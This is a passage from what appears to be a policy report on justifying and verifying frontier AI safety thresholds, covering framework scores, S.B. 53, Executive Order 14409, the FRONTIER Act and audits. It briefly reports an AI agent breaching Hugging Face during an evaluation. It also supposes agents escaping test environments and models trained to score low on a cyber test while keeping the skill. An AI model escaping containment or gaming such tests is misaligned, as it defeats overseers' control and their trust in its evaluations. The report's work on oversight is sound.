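The guidance calls the figure of a hundred arbitrary. If engineers later find that a new type of aircraft has a thousand such failures, they know which assumption to revisit. A frontier developer could explain its requirements just as frankly today, even though it has no accident record comparable to aviation's.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, assessed the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria, drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers first scored each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100%, and two others checked the scores for consistency. The totals ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The last column below shows what a company would score if it copied the best practice found anywhere for each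 criterion.

| Area | Median score | Score with every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Thresholds and their justification are in the second row, where the highest score is lower than in any other row. No company documented a process for deciding how much risk to accept. None showed in advance that its thresholds and safeguards would together keep the risk below a stated level. Google DeepMind came closest, with 50% on that criterion, because it linked its security levels to particular threats. Six companies scored 10% or less.

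Even the companies that gave figures for the harm left out most of their reasoning. xAI's framework refers to more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of misuse. OpenAI's refers to thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Neither company specifies what probability of such a disaster it would accept, and a reader can't tell why OpenAI's figure for damage is at least a hundred times xAI's.

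The SaferAI researchers suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, but that good methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet. This probably explains part of the low ceiling. But a company can write down why it chose a number without any new method.

The scores have limits. They measure whether a published framework contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is good, so a company could earn points for a threshold that is far too high. Some companies may do more in private than they publish. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Anthropic's score is for the May 2025 version of its framework, which the company replaced in February 2026.

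### Commitments that change

Two companies revised their frameworks during the study, and both weakened some commitments without giving a clear reason. Google DeepMind had defined one danger level as AI that substantially speeds up AI research, "e.g. 2x" compared with 2020–2024 rates. The next version only compares the speed with "historical rates". Google DeepMind had also committed that it "will" update safety cases after further testing, but under the later version it "may" do so if monitoring makes this necessary.

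xAI replaced a firm commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards with a statement that it may give vetted testers access to fuller versions of its publications. Its draft framework had also contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds, and the final framework, published in August, no longer contained them. Without a written reason, outsiders cannot tell whether xAI removed the thresholds because it found they were badly chosen or because they were inconvenient.

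Anthropic handled a bigger change more openly. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the promise to pause development unilaterally if safeguards were inadequate. The company published a long explanation, so people who think the decision was wrong can respond to its reasons.

California's S.B. 53 requires large developers to publish such explanations within 30 days of a material change. The proposed FRONTIER Act contains a matching duty. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers both S.B. 53 and the EU AI Act, says the company will update the document as its processes and legal requirements change, so the duty should apply fairly often.

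The duty has two weaknesses. First, it applies only to changes. A developer has to describe its original thresholds but not defend them, so it could publish a 60% limit with no reason and owe an explanation only when it raised the limit to 70%. There would then be no original reason to compare with the justification for the change. Second, S.B. 53 doesn't specify what a justification must contain. In State Farm, a court could make NHTSA reconsider because its reasons were poor. Under S.B. 53, a developer that published a poor reason would probably have complied, unless the reason was materially false or misleading.

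OpenAI's governance framework is separate from its better-known Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. If the legal duty covers only the compliance document, a company could weaken the better-known one without having to justify the change under S.B. 53.

### Reasons written after the decision

Sceptics can fairly object that a company will decide what it wants to do and then write a justification to match. This has happened with safety cases. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. A 2009 independent review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the aircraft's recent safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and had missed the hazards that probably caused the fire.

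A committee can help prevent this problem by publishing the record with the draft requirement, before anyone knows how the next models score. American courts apply a similar rule. In State Farm, the Supreme Court judged NHTSA by the reasons it had given at the time and refused to consider those its lawyers offered later. An AI developer could fix its reasons in the same way by giving an outside body a dated copy of the record.

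Dating the record would not have saved the Nimrod, because its safety case was wrong from the start. Someone also has to look for reasons why the system might be unsafe. Still, even a self-serving reason is useful if it makes a claim that others can check. Suppose a developer raises its limit to 70%, claiming that models below that score can't finish the hospital attack. If an outside team then gets a model that scored 65% to finish the attack, the developer's reason no longer holds, and it can't easily invent another.

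### Reasons that reveal too much

An honest account of how a model could help someone make a weapon might help them make it. This is a good reason to keep some details secret, but it applies to less of the record than one might expect. In the cyber record, an attacker could learn something from a detailed path or from how the safeguards failed. They would learn very little from the six models' results, the costs on both sides or the events that trigger a review.

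xAI has published five concrete steps by which someone might use AI to design a biological or chemical weapon, and the SaferAI researchers treat this as the best current practice. A public account of a dangerous path therefore seems possible if it stays general enough.

For the rest, Ziosi and colleagues recommend that companies publish their risk assessments under clear rules on what they may redact. Under S.B. 53, a developer may remove details from its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. The exception for trade secrets is risky because a company could claim that its reason for a threshold is a trade secret. An independent reviewer with access to the full text, as STREAM suggests for biological tests, could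 check such claims.

### Precision that the evidence does not support

Numbers in a justification can make a guess look like a measurement. OpenAI has proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, where lower scores are better. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options.

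Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Comparison is hard partly because models split text into pieces differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, but the first splits it into 200 pieces and the second into 250. If the first has a perplexity of 8, the second has 8^(200/250), or about 5.3. A requirement for models with a perplexity below 6 would then apply only to the second. OpenAI has published its own models' progress on this measure, but InfoCom reports that the values come from the company's internal code and that outsiders can't verify them.

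A standard could fix part of this by measuring perplexity per character on the same passages for everyone. It would still need to explain why a particular value is dangerous, and giving the value to two decimal places might distract people from a missing explanation.

A rule with a threshold needs a specific number, so leaving numbers out doesn't solve the problem. The justification can be less exact than the threshold. In the cyber case, the committee could write that the evidence supports any limit from 55% to 65%, that it chose 57% because missing a dangerous model would do far more harm than delaying a harmless one, and that it would move the limit if more simulations narrowed the range. NHTSA defended its withdrawal of the airbag rule partly by arguing that the benefits were uncertain. The Supreme Court accepted that agencies often have to act without firm evidence, but held that citing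 "substantial uncertainty" was not an explanation. NHTSA had to show what the evidence did support and why that led to its decision.

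## Who approves the tests and the testers

Someone with authority has to accept the hypothetical cyber test suite before its results can delay a release. A government can choose the tests itself, license outside bodies that choose their own, or let the developer choose and have an outside auditor check the developer's work. In 2026, American officials and lawmakers tried or proposed all three approaches.

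| Arrangement | Who chooses the test | Who judges the result | US example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government test | An agency | The same agency | Executive Order 14409 |
| Licensed verifier | The verifier, if the regulator accepts its plan | The verifier | FRONTIER Act, for the very largest developers |
| Developer's choice | The developer | An auditor, who checks that the developer followed its own framework | FRONTIER Act, for large developers; Illinois's SB 315 |

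All of these arrangements leave someone to decide without evidence that a test is valid, but they differ in who decides and in how likely anyone is to notice a bad decision.

### A classified benchmark

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs national security agencies to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. A model that reaches a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Its developer may then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get the model (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The 30-day maximum is about 21 working days, just over the 20 business days that the EU Code treats as appropriate for most evaluations.

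The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models are covered. According to IAPS, a think tank, the director must first consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the cybersecurity agency CISA, among others. NIST is consulted on the process and the threshold but does not decide them.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and rules on each model. No outside experts can catch errors. Suppose the NSA's harness discarded a model's reasoning after every step, as the official ARC-AGI-3 harness did with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI could find the fault in the ARC-AGI-3 harness because it could run the public games itself. With a classified benchmark, the NSA would have to find the mistake itself.

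The order also required a framework for taking part. In *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the White House completed it by its August deadline, but the government did not publish it. Biometric Update points out that the order sets out no appeal process, so a developer that thought the NSA had misjudged its model would have no formal way to challenge the decision.

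These gaps matter less while developers can refuse to take part. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, warns that companies could come to feel obliged to follow the scheme. The scheme would then have a worse version of the problem that defeated NHTSA's airbag rule, because a developer can't run a classified benchmark on its own, whereas Chrysler could at least buy a dummy that met the specification and crash a car with it.

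### What has to stay secret

There are good reasons to classify the tasks. A published set of realistic hacking problems would help attackers choose and train their own models, and developers could train on the answers. Some tasks may also depend on software flaws that only the government knows about.

These reasons apply much less to the threshold and the general method. An article in Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the benchmark classified but publishing a screening rule, based on computing power or capability, so developers know whether to expect a review. US export controls on computer hardware already use public measures such as processor speed in this way. Another article in the same publication contrasts the order with drug approval and vehicle safety, where some mix of published criteria, public comment and reviewable records lets outsiders check the government's work.

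The Federation of American Scientists proposes keeping the classified benchmark but having outside assessors review the evaluation standards. The Department of Defense would appoint federally funded research centres to do this, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers, and they already have secure buildings and suitable staff. Government agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would also publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner, because the order has none.

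This would be a clear improvement, although the centres would be more independent of developers than of the government, because the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, would appoint them. They would probably be most useful as extra laboratories. The Federation names four centres, and if each of them and the NSA ran the benchmark on the same model, the government would have a five-laboratory trial like the invented one. It could then publish the reproducibility figure without revealing any of the tasks.

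NIST's own testing is an older and more open example of government testing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* mentions NIST's earlier agreements with AI companies. In August 2024, NIST's US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, agreed with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their major models before and after release. The institute and its British counterpart later published reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which shows that a government can test unreleased models and still explain much of what it did. But the agreements were voluntary and gave the institute no power to stop a release, so it never had to justify a pass mark.

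### Licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), a 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, leaves the choice of test to independent verification organisations (IVOs), outside bodies that the Commerce Department licenses to assess whether a developer keeps catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. Only "very large" developers would need an IVO. These are companies that, over the previous three years, took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

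An applicant for a licence must submit a plan that covers:

- the benchmarks, metrics, technologies and methods it will use to judge a developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards
- how it will prescribe corrective action and check that the developer carries it out
- how its methods will keep up with changes in frontier models and the companies that build them
- any subcontractors
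- the technical qualifications of the people who will do the work.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would decide each application. To grant a licence, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that "every element" of its plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation. Expert panels on particular risks can advise. The Under Secretary must also write minimum requirements for assessments. These could include a common harness or a set number of runs, but the bill doesn't require either.

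A licensed IVO must report on its client developer at least every six months, and the government gets each report at the same time as the developer. The developer has 14 days to say how it will respond to any recommendations, and the IVO then has seven days to give an opinion on whether the planned response is enough. If new information overturns an earlier favourable finding, the IVO must report again within a week. The assessments cover models the developer uses only internally as well as those it sells.

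An IVO can't block a release. The bill sets fines of up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to respond. It sets none specifically for leaving a weakness unfixed, but Commerce's regulations must address when corrective action is mandatory. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend the model. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of the bill's two main sponsors, notes that the Secretary would have to justify the order if the developer asked for a hearing. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed the IVO model, supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to act before a catastrophe is imminent.

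### Benefits against catastrophic risk

The bill sets the same standard for every IVO. Mitigation is acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

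As an invented example, suppose a model brings benefits of $10 billion a year and the worst realistic catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The model is acceptable if the yearly chance of that catastrophe is below 1%. One IVO might estimate the chance at 1 in 1,000, an expected loss of $1 billion, and pass the model. Another might estimate it at 1 in 50, an expected loss of $20 billion, and fail it. No existing test could show which is right, since even the laboratory trial with novices left it unclear how much AI helps.

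The standard also allows more danger as models become more useful. A model worth $100 billion a year could have a 9% chance each year of causing the same catastrophe and still pass. That may be how cost-benefit analysis should work, but few people would expect a safety law to permit it.

A more technical weakness is that the standard compares total benefits with total risk. Suppose a $50 million safeguard would halve the risk from the model with benefits of $10 billion and an expected loss of $1 billion. The safeguard would save $500 million a year in expected losses, ten times its cost, but the standard wouldn't require it because the benefits already outweigh the risk. The rule for the hospital network in the earlier justification record was stricter, because it compared each safeguard's benefit with its cost.

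### Judging a test that nobody can name

Licensing appeals to people who think government can't write good tests quickly enough. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law, so competing verifiers are better than a single method fixed in statute. But under licensing, a regulator that can't name a valid test still has to decide whether an applicant's test is adequate.

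Judging a test is easier than inventing one, up to a point. The Under Secretary could ask each applicant for a trial between laboratories, a written decision rule and evidence about elicitation, and turn down applicants who had none of these. Comparing several plans would show which are weak. The FDA does something similar when a manufacturer proposes its own method instead of a recognised standard.

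That approach can expose a careless applicant, but it can't produce evidence that doesn't exist. Suppose an applicant proposes the cyber suite with a 60% limit. To find that element adequate, the Under Secretary would need to know how dangerous a model that scores 60% is, and the applicant doesn't know this either. The FDA can check a new method against clinical results and decades of accident reports, but hardly any comparable evidence exists for an engineered virus or an agent that escapes its operator.

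The wording makes this harder, because a plan must be adequate "to ensure" acceptable mitigation, and an honest regulator might conclude that no current plan is. The duty to hire an IVO starts only a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with the capacity to take on a client, so if nobody gets a licence, the duty never begins. A lenient regulator would avoid that outcome, but its licences would imply more certainty than the evidence supports. A regulator could more easily find, truthfully, that a plan used the best methods available, which is close to the EU Code's "state of the art".

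A strict reading would also leave a gap between federal and state law. As introduced, the bill bars new state auditing and verification obligations even if no IVO exists yet. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) calls the bill the strongest federal proposal so far but wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready.

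The Under Secretary would have to give reasons for the general regulations, because the bill applies section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act to them. That section doesn't cover decisions on individual licences, and the bill doesn't require the Under Secretary to publish a plan or explain why it is adequate. The public would see the IVO's methods only in its redacted reports.

### Methods that become obsolete

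The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if new technology makes its methods obsolete. This is a sensible way to deal with tests that models outgrow, but it may be too drastic. If three IVOs all relied on the same cyber suite and the next generation of models completed nearly every task, all three would face revocation in the same month. The largest developers would then have no licensed assessor just when their models had become more capable.

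The required plan for keeping methods up to date should prevent the worst cases. An IVO could also change its suite without losing its licence, because departing from the plan is a ground for revocation only if it materially impairs the IVO's work. Still, a regulator with few IVOs to choose from would probably hesitate to call any of their methods obsolete. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a newsletter commentary from Amuse on X, warns of a bottleneck in which scarce assessors decide which companies can compete. The sponsors evidently expected a problem like this, because the bill requires a yearly report on the number, capacity and independence of licensed IVOs.

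### Whether results in the field expose bad verifiers

Supporters such as Fathom respond to the problem of judging tests in advance by pointing out that the government can revoke a verifier's licence if its work proves inadequate in practice. If the regulator can tell from results which verifiers are good, it doesn't need to get every licensing decision right.

This works well when failures are common. A lift inspector who passes unsafe lifts will soon have a record of breakdowns. It works badly for rare catastrophes. Suppose a careless IVO passes models that each have a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, a careful IVO passes models with a 0.1% chance, and each IVO has 20 models in use.

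| Evidence after starting at even odds | Chance that the IVO is the careless one |
|---|---|
| One year without a catastrophe | 45% |
| Ten years without a catastrophe | 14% |
| One catastrophe, with one model | 91% |

A regulator learns almost nothing from a year without a failure. It would take about 15 years to have a 95% chance of seeing the careless IVO fail at least once, and by then the models and the IVO's methods would have changed many times. The regulator gets strong evidence only from a failure, which is what the law is meant to prevent.

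Smaller incidents are a better guide. If agents escaped their test environments once a year per model under the careless IVO and once in ten years under the careful one, a single year with 20 models would easily tell the two apart. The bill requires developers to report critical safety incidents, including any loss of control of a model, within 72 hours. In July 2026, an agent built on OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. An incident like that would put a verifier's methods in doubt long before a catastrophe.

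This works only if small incidents resemble large ones. Break-ins by agents probably reveal something about the chance of a much worse break-in. There may be no such warning for biological weapons, because a novice who tries to make a virus with a model's help and fails has good reason to keep quiet.

The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified fail to reach acceptable mitigation, even if no disaster has occurred. The IVO can keep its licence if it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer didn't carry out. Proving the failure without a catastrophe would require some other measure of risk, and so the valid test that licensing was supposed to make unnecessary. Even a catastrophe wouldn't prove the failure, because a model with only a 0.1% chance of causing one could still do so.

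A second assessment would be more practical. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate earlier findings. If the regulator regularly had two IVOs assess the same model independently, it would learn how far their verdicts differ. A large gap would show that at least one assessment was flawed, without anyone having to get hurt first, though agreement wouldn't prove that both were right.

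Lawsuits would do little to discipline IVOs, so an IVO with weak methods would risk little more than its licence. A licensed IVO would be immune from claims over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, except for deaths or serious injuries that result from its wilful misconduct. The victim would need clear and convincing evidence of that misconduct, and an IVO that had followed its legal obligations couldn't be guilty of it. This protection may be necessary to attract applicants, since few organisations could survive a claim for a billion dollars.

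### The bill after the November elections, and California's voluntary scheme

The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In September, its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Democrats then won majorities in both chambers. According to a Politico report cited by Lau, Frame and colleagues in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), Trahan, the Democratic sponsor, is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes.

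Under the proposal in her 19 November summary, states could keep laws that protect people better than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that the full text had still not been released. The July version will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so the licensing rules described above may change before anyone votes on them.

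Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting a rival bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Josh Gottheimer, another Democrat, thinks third-party audits are not enough and wants compulsory government review of the most advanced models. OpenAI supports independent reviews, as CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026) reports. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes openings for a law with support from both parties, but calls its scope and timing uncertain because Republicans still hold the White House.

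California was the first to act. On 9 September 2026, its governor signed SB 813, which creates a voluntary scheme for independent verification, and the state has until January 2028 to take the first official steps. A voluntary scheme lets a regulator practise judging verifiers before anything depends on the result, but developers that expect a bad report can stay out. The 2025 version of AB 1405, a separate Californian measure, would require auditors to enrol with a state agency and let members of the public report auditors' misconduct.

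Neither measure would obviously conflict with the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which bars states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers. A voluntary scheme places no obligations on developers, and rules for auditors don't apply to developers.

### Audits against the developer's own rules

The third arrangement, under the FRONTIER Act, is less demanding for everyone involved. "Large" developers, those with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years, would choose their own risk thresholds and hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor would report whether the developer had substantially complied with its own framework, describe any material departures and assess its internal controls.

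An auditor can check whether a developer followed its own framework without knowing which tests are valid. If the framework requires the developer to run the cyber suite before each release and add safeguards when the score is above 60%, the auditor checks the dates, the scores and the safeguards. If the framework sets the threshold at 90%, the auditor uses that threshold instead. A developer with a lax framework can therefore get a better report than one that set itself a hard target and narrowly missed it.

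Illinois's SB 315, a state law, also relies on outside auditors. The July version of the federal bill would replace such state rules, while Trahan's November summary would let stricter ones stand. The White House accord of 29 September 2026 also relies on an outside auditor, but has no law behind it. Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed it, and the Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company that ignored its auditor would risk embarrassment but no fine under the accord.

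"Audit" can mean anything from a week of reading documents to permanent access to a company's computers. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish between such audits. Level 1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems. At Levels 2 and 3, the auditor has to take less on trust. Level 4 is continuous verification that should hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditors. The paper recommends Level 1 as a starting point for frontier developers and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

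Such levels would help a regulator write a clear requirement, since "a Level 2 audit" is harder to weaken than "an independent audit". But they measure confidence in the auditor's findings, not whether the limits being audited are strict enough. A Level 4 audit could establish beyond doubt that a developer had obeyed a 90% limit, even if that limit was far too high.

Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, said at a panel in December that lawmakers must first define what an AI audit would measure and against which standard (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He suggested turning to bodies such as ISO. Their existing standards could support an audit of management, but they set no limit on an AI system's dangerous skills.

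### Choosing and paying the verifier

Doug Fiefia, a Utah state lawmaker on the same panel, was more concerned about companies that select and pay their own auditors. Both private arrangements have this problem. The FRONTIER Act forbids large developers and their auditors from holding a financial interest in each other. It also bars payment for the yearly audit from depending on the result. For IVOs, the bill leaves most of the detail to conflict-of-interest regulations, and it has no rule against replacing a strict IVO with a more lenient one.

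Competition could make this worse, even if every IVO is honest. Suppose five licensed IVOs use the same cyber suite but start demanding safeguards at 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70%. A developer whose model scores 67% will want the fifth. Over time, the lenient IVO would gain clients, and the strict ones would have to relax their limits or close. If the government instead assigned an IVO at random, the developer would have to add safeguards four times out of five.

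Commerce could prevent this by requiring every IVO to act at 60% or lower. But it would then have chosen a test and a threshold itself, which licensing was meant to avoid. Without such a minimum, IVOs that are free to develop better methods can also offer easier ones.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published by Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan in 2013, shows how much the choice of auditor can matter. Factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. The researchers introduced these auditing changes together, so the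 experiment can't show which mattered most.

Assigning IVOs at random and paying them from a levy on developers would be a modest amendment to the FRONTIER Act, which already charges large developers a registration fee. Gujarat's rechecks would be harder to copy. A second team there could measure the same chimney and learn whether the auditor had lied, but a second team testing a frontier model might get a different result even if both teams were honest. The regulator would first need to know how much honest verifiers disagree.

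## Whether binding standards should wait for settled tests

A government that has no trusted test for the severe risks of frontier AI could hold back from binding standards until it has one. The argument for doing so runs as follows:

A binding requirement must be checkable, and checking it requires an accepted test. No accepted test exists for the severe risks of frontier AI, so binding requirements on those risks are premature.

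This is a good argument against writing a permanent pass mark into a statute. It is much weaker against other binding requirements, mainly because regulators can check a lot without an accepted test.

### Who argues for waiting, and why

The Sixth Circuit reasoned in much this way in 1972, when it delayed the airbag rule until NHTSA had a better crash-test dummy. In AI, the Institute for Security and Technology comes close to this view on recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up AI development, arguing that a duty to monitor it can't bind anyone "until the measurement exists". OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026 would make government evaluation compulsory for the most capable models, but only once CAISI has enough expertise and capacity. Daniel King, of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, thinks it "would be a mistake" to write today's technical standards into statute.

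None of them opposes binding rules altogether. King supports the FRONTIER Act and its licensed verifiers. OpenAI wants Congress to adopt the duties several states already impose. The institute worries most that Congress might cancel state laws years before the federal tests meant to replace them exist.

A law can lock in a bad test, which is one reason for caution. King expects that criteria suited to today's models will end up with the wrong numbers or stop applying at all. The model itself may also stop being the right thing to regulate, if the danger comes mostly from how other companies customise it. But this is a reason to keep the test out of the statute. A regulator can replace a test suite in a published list, or accept alternative methods as the EU Code does, without asking Congress to amend the law.

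Developers could also train their models to the test, which for a limit on hacking skill means training a model to do badly. Suppose a model completes 140 of the 200 tasks in the invented cyber suite, or 70%, and 28 of its successes use the same type of web attack. If the developer removes only that skill, the score falls to 56% and the model passes, but an attacker could still use it to break in by another route.

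Finally, passing a test can protect the developer of an unsafe product. A developer whose model scored 52% could tell a court that it had met the official standard. Its staff might also skip safeguards they would otherwise have added as a precaution.

### What regulators can check without a test

It seems right that a binding requirement must be checkable, because a company that faces heavy penalties should be able to find out what it has to do. But some requirements can be checked without settled safety tests. The Institute for Security and Technology considers published frameworks and transparency reports the easiest part of OpenAI's blueprint to put into law, because templates already exist. Whistleblower protection is also fairly easy to put into law, since American financial law has long included it. A court does not need to know how dangerous a company's models are to decide whether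 the company punished an employee for speaking up.

Some things can be checked even for recursive self-improvement. In August 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants binding federal standards, published a detailed plan called *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. It would require developers to report every quarter how much of their computing power goes to autonomous research and what share of the results a human examined, and to report any major change within four business days. These figures can support a duty to disclose but not a limit, because they don't show how close a system is to improving itself without help.

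Rules that don't depend on tests can still be hard to put into effect. In 2022, Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents. Four years later, the Institute for Security and Technology points out, there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. A duty to report "critical safety incidents" in AI could stall in the same way.

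### Aircraft software and the billion-hour problem

Tests can't show that aircraft software is as reliable as the rest of the aircraft has to be. Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours excludes software faults, according to Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993). But researchers have asked whether tests could hold critical software to the same figure. Suppose engineers run the software without a single failure and want 95% confidence that it fails less than once per billion hours. If failures occur at a constant rate, the necessary testing time *t* follows from the chance of seeing none:

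> e^(−t / 1,000,000,000) = 0.05, so t ≈ 3,000,000,000 hours

That is about 340,000 years for one aircraft. Testing many copies at once shortens the time, but not enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would come after 114 years on average. Distinguishing that system from one ten times more likely to fail would take about 342 years.

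Finding and fixing faults doesn't avoid the problem. Butler and Finelli took failure data from six programs and assumed each would keep improving at its early rate. Finding just the last fault before a program reached the target would then take between 45,000 and 680,000 years of testing.

Littlewood and Strigini calculated what a clean record shows to someone who knows nothing else about the system:

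> chance of another t hours without failure = t₀ / (t₀ + t), after t₀ hours without failure

After 1,000 hours without failure, the system has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. Its chance of running for a million is only about 0.1%. Confidence that it will run for anything close to a billion hours has to come from other evidence.

Regulators nevertheless certify aircraft software, largely on evidence of how companies made it. The usual standard is DO-178C, from the aviation standards body RTCA. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls it "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of compliance in *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). DO-178C lists objectives, activities that satisfy them, and the evidence a company must keep. Software must meet more objectives if its failure would be more serious.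 At the most critical level, for example, testers must show that each condition in a decision in the code can change the outcome by itself.

DO-178C gives no guidance on models that predict reliability from development data. According to a passage quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". The committee published the standard anyway. The premise that checking needs an accepted test is therefore false in aviation, at least if that means a test of the final result.

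Frontier AI has a similar problem with rare misbehaviour. Showing with 95% confidence that a model misbehaves less than once in a billion tasks would take about three billion tasks with no misbehaviour. At a million tasks a day, that would take more than eight years, far longer than most models stay in use. OpenAI's simulated deployment of Astra had 54,218 tasks. The cyber suite avoids this problem because it measures something that capable models do often.

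### Why a good process may still give a bad result

Process evidence doesn't show that the product is safe. In Littlewood and Strigini's paraphrase (*Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, 2011), the earlier DO-178B required a very low failure rate, but since nobody could prove one, "some other, insufficient method of certification will be adopted". They admitted that some people called this a caricature, but they found little hard evidence of how much the recommended practices help. For example, nobody collects figures on how often a property that engineers have "proved" turns out to be false.

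Their 1993 paper shows that a good record is weak evidence. If a process has succeeded in all *n* of its previous projects, and an observer knows nothing else, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, that is about 92%, which leaves an 8% chance that the next product misses its target, perhaps by a wide margin. A long test without failures would add some confidence, but not nearly enough to reach one in a billion. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, writes that the expensive analyses behind such safety claims "are so often wrong".

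The objection is stronger for AI. Aircraft makers can rely on decades of flights, and they often change a proven design in small steps, whereas a frontier developer's perfect process record might cover only a handful of models. Nor can anyone reliably trace a model's refusal to help a hacker to particular weights, the way aircraft engineers can trace a requirement to particular lines of code.

Process evidence can therefore justify a duty to do the work, but not a certificate that a model is safe. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that regulators could openly set less demanding requirements at first and treat the decision as one about acceptable risk. For a frontier model, a regulator might say that it accepts up to one serious failure in 100,000 tasks during the first months of use. Many people would object to that figure, but they would be debating a stated level of risk, and about 300,000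 tasks without a serious failure could support it.

### How well tests serve each risk

The premise that no accepted test exists treats all severe risks alike, although the gap is much wider for some than for others.

| Risk | What tests can show now | What is missing | What could bind now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Whether a model can break into a test system | An agreed harness, and a firm link to real attacks | A provisional limit on scores |
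| Biological weapons | Whether a model answers experts' questions | Trials with novices and current models | Precautions above a score, without treating lower scores as safe |
| Harmful manipulation | How a model affects people in particular situations | A score that holds across situations | Tests of set scenarios, with published results |
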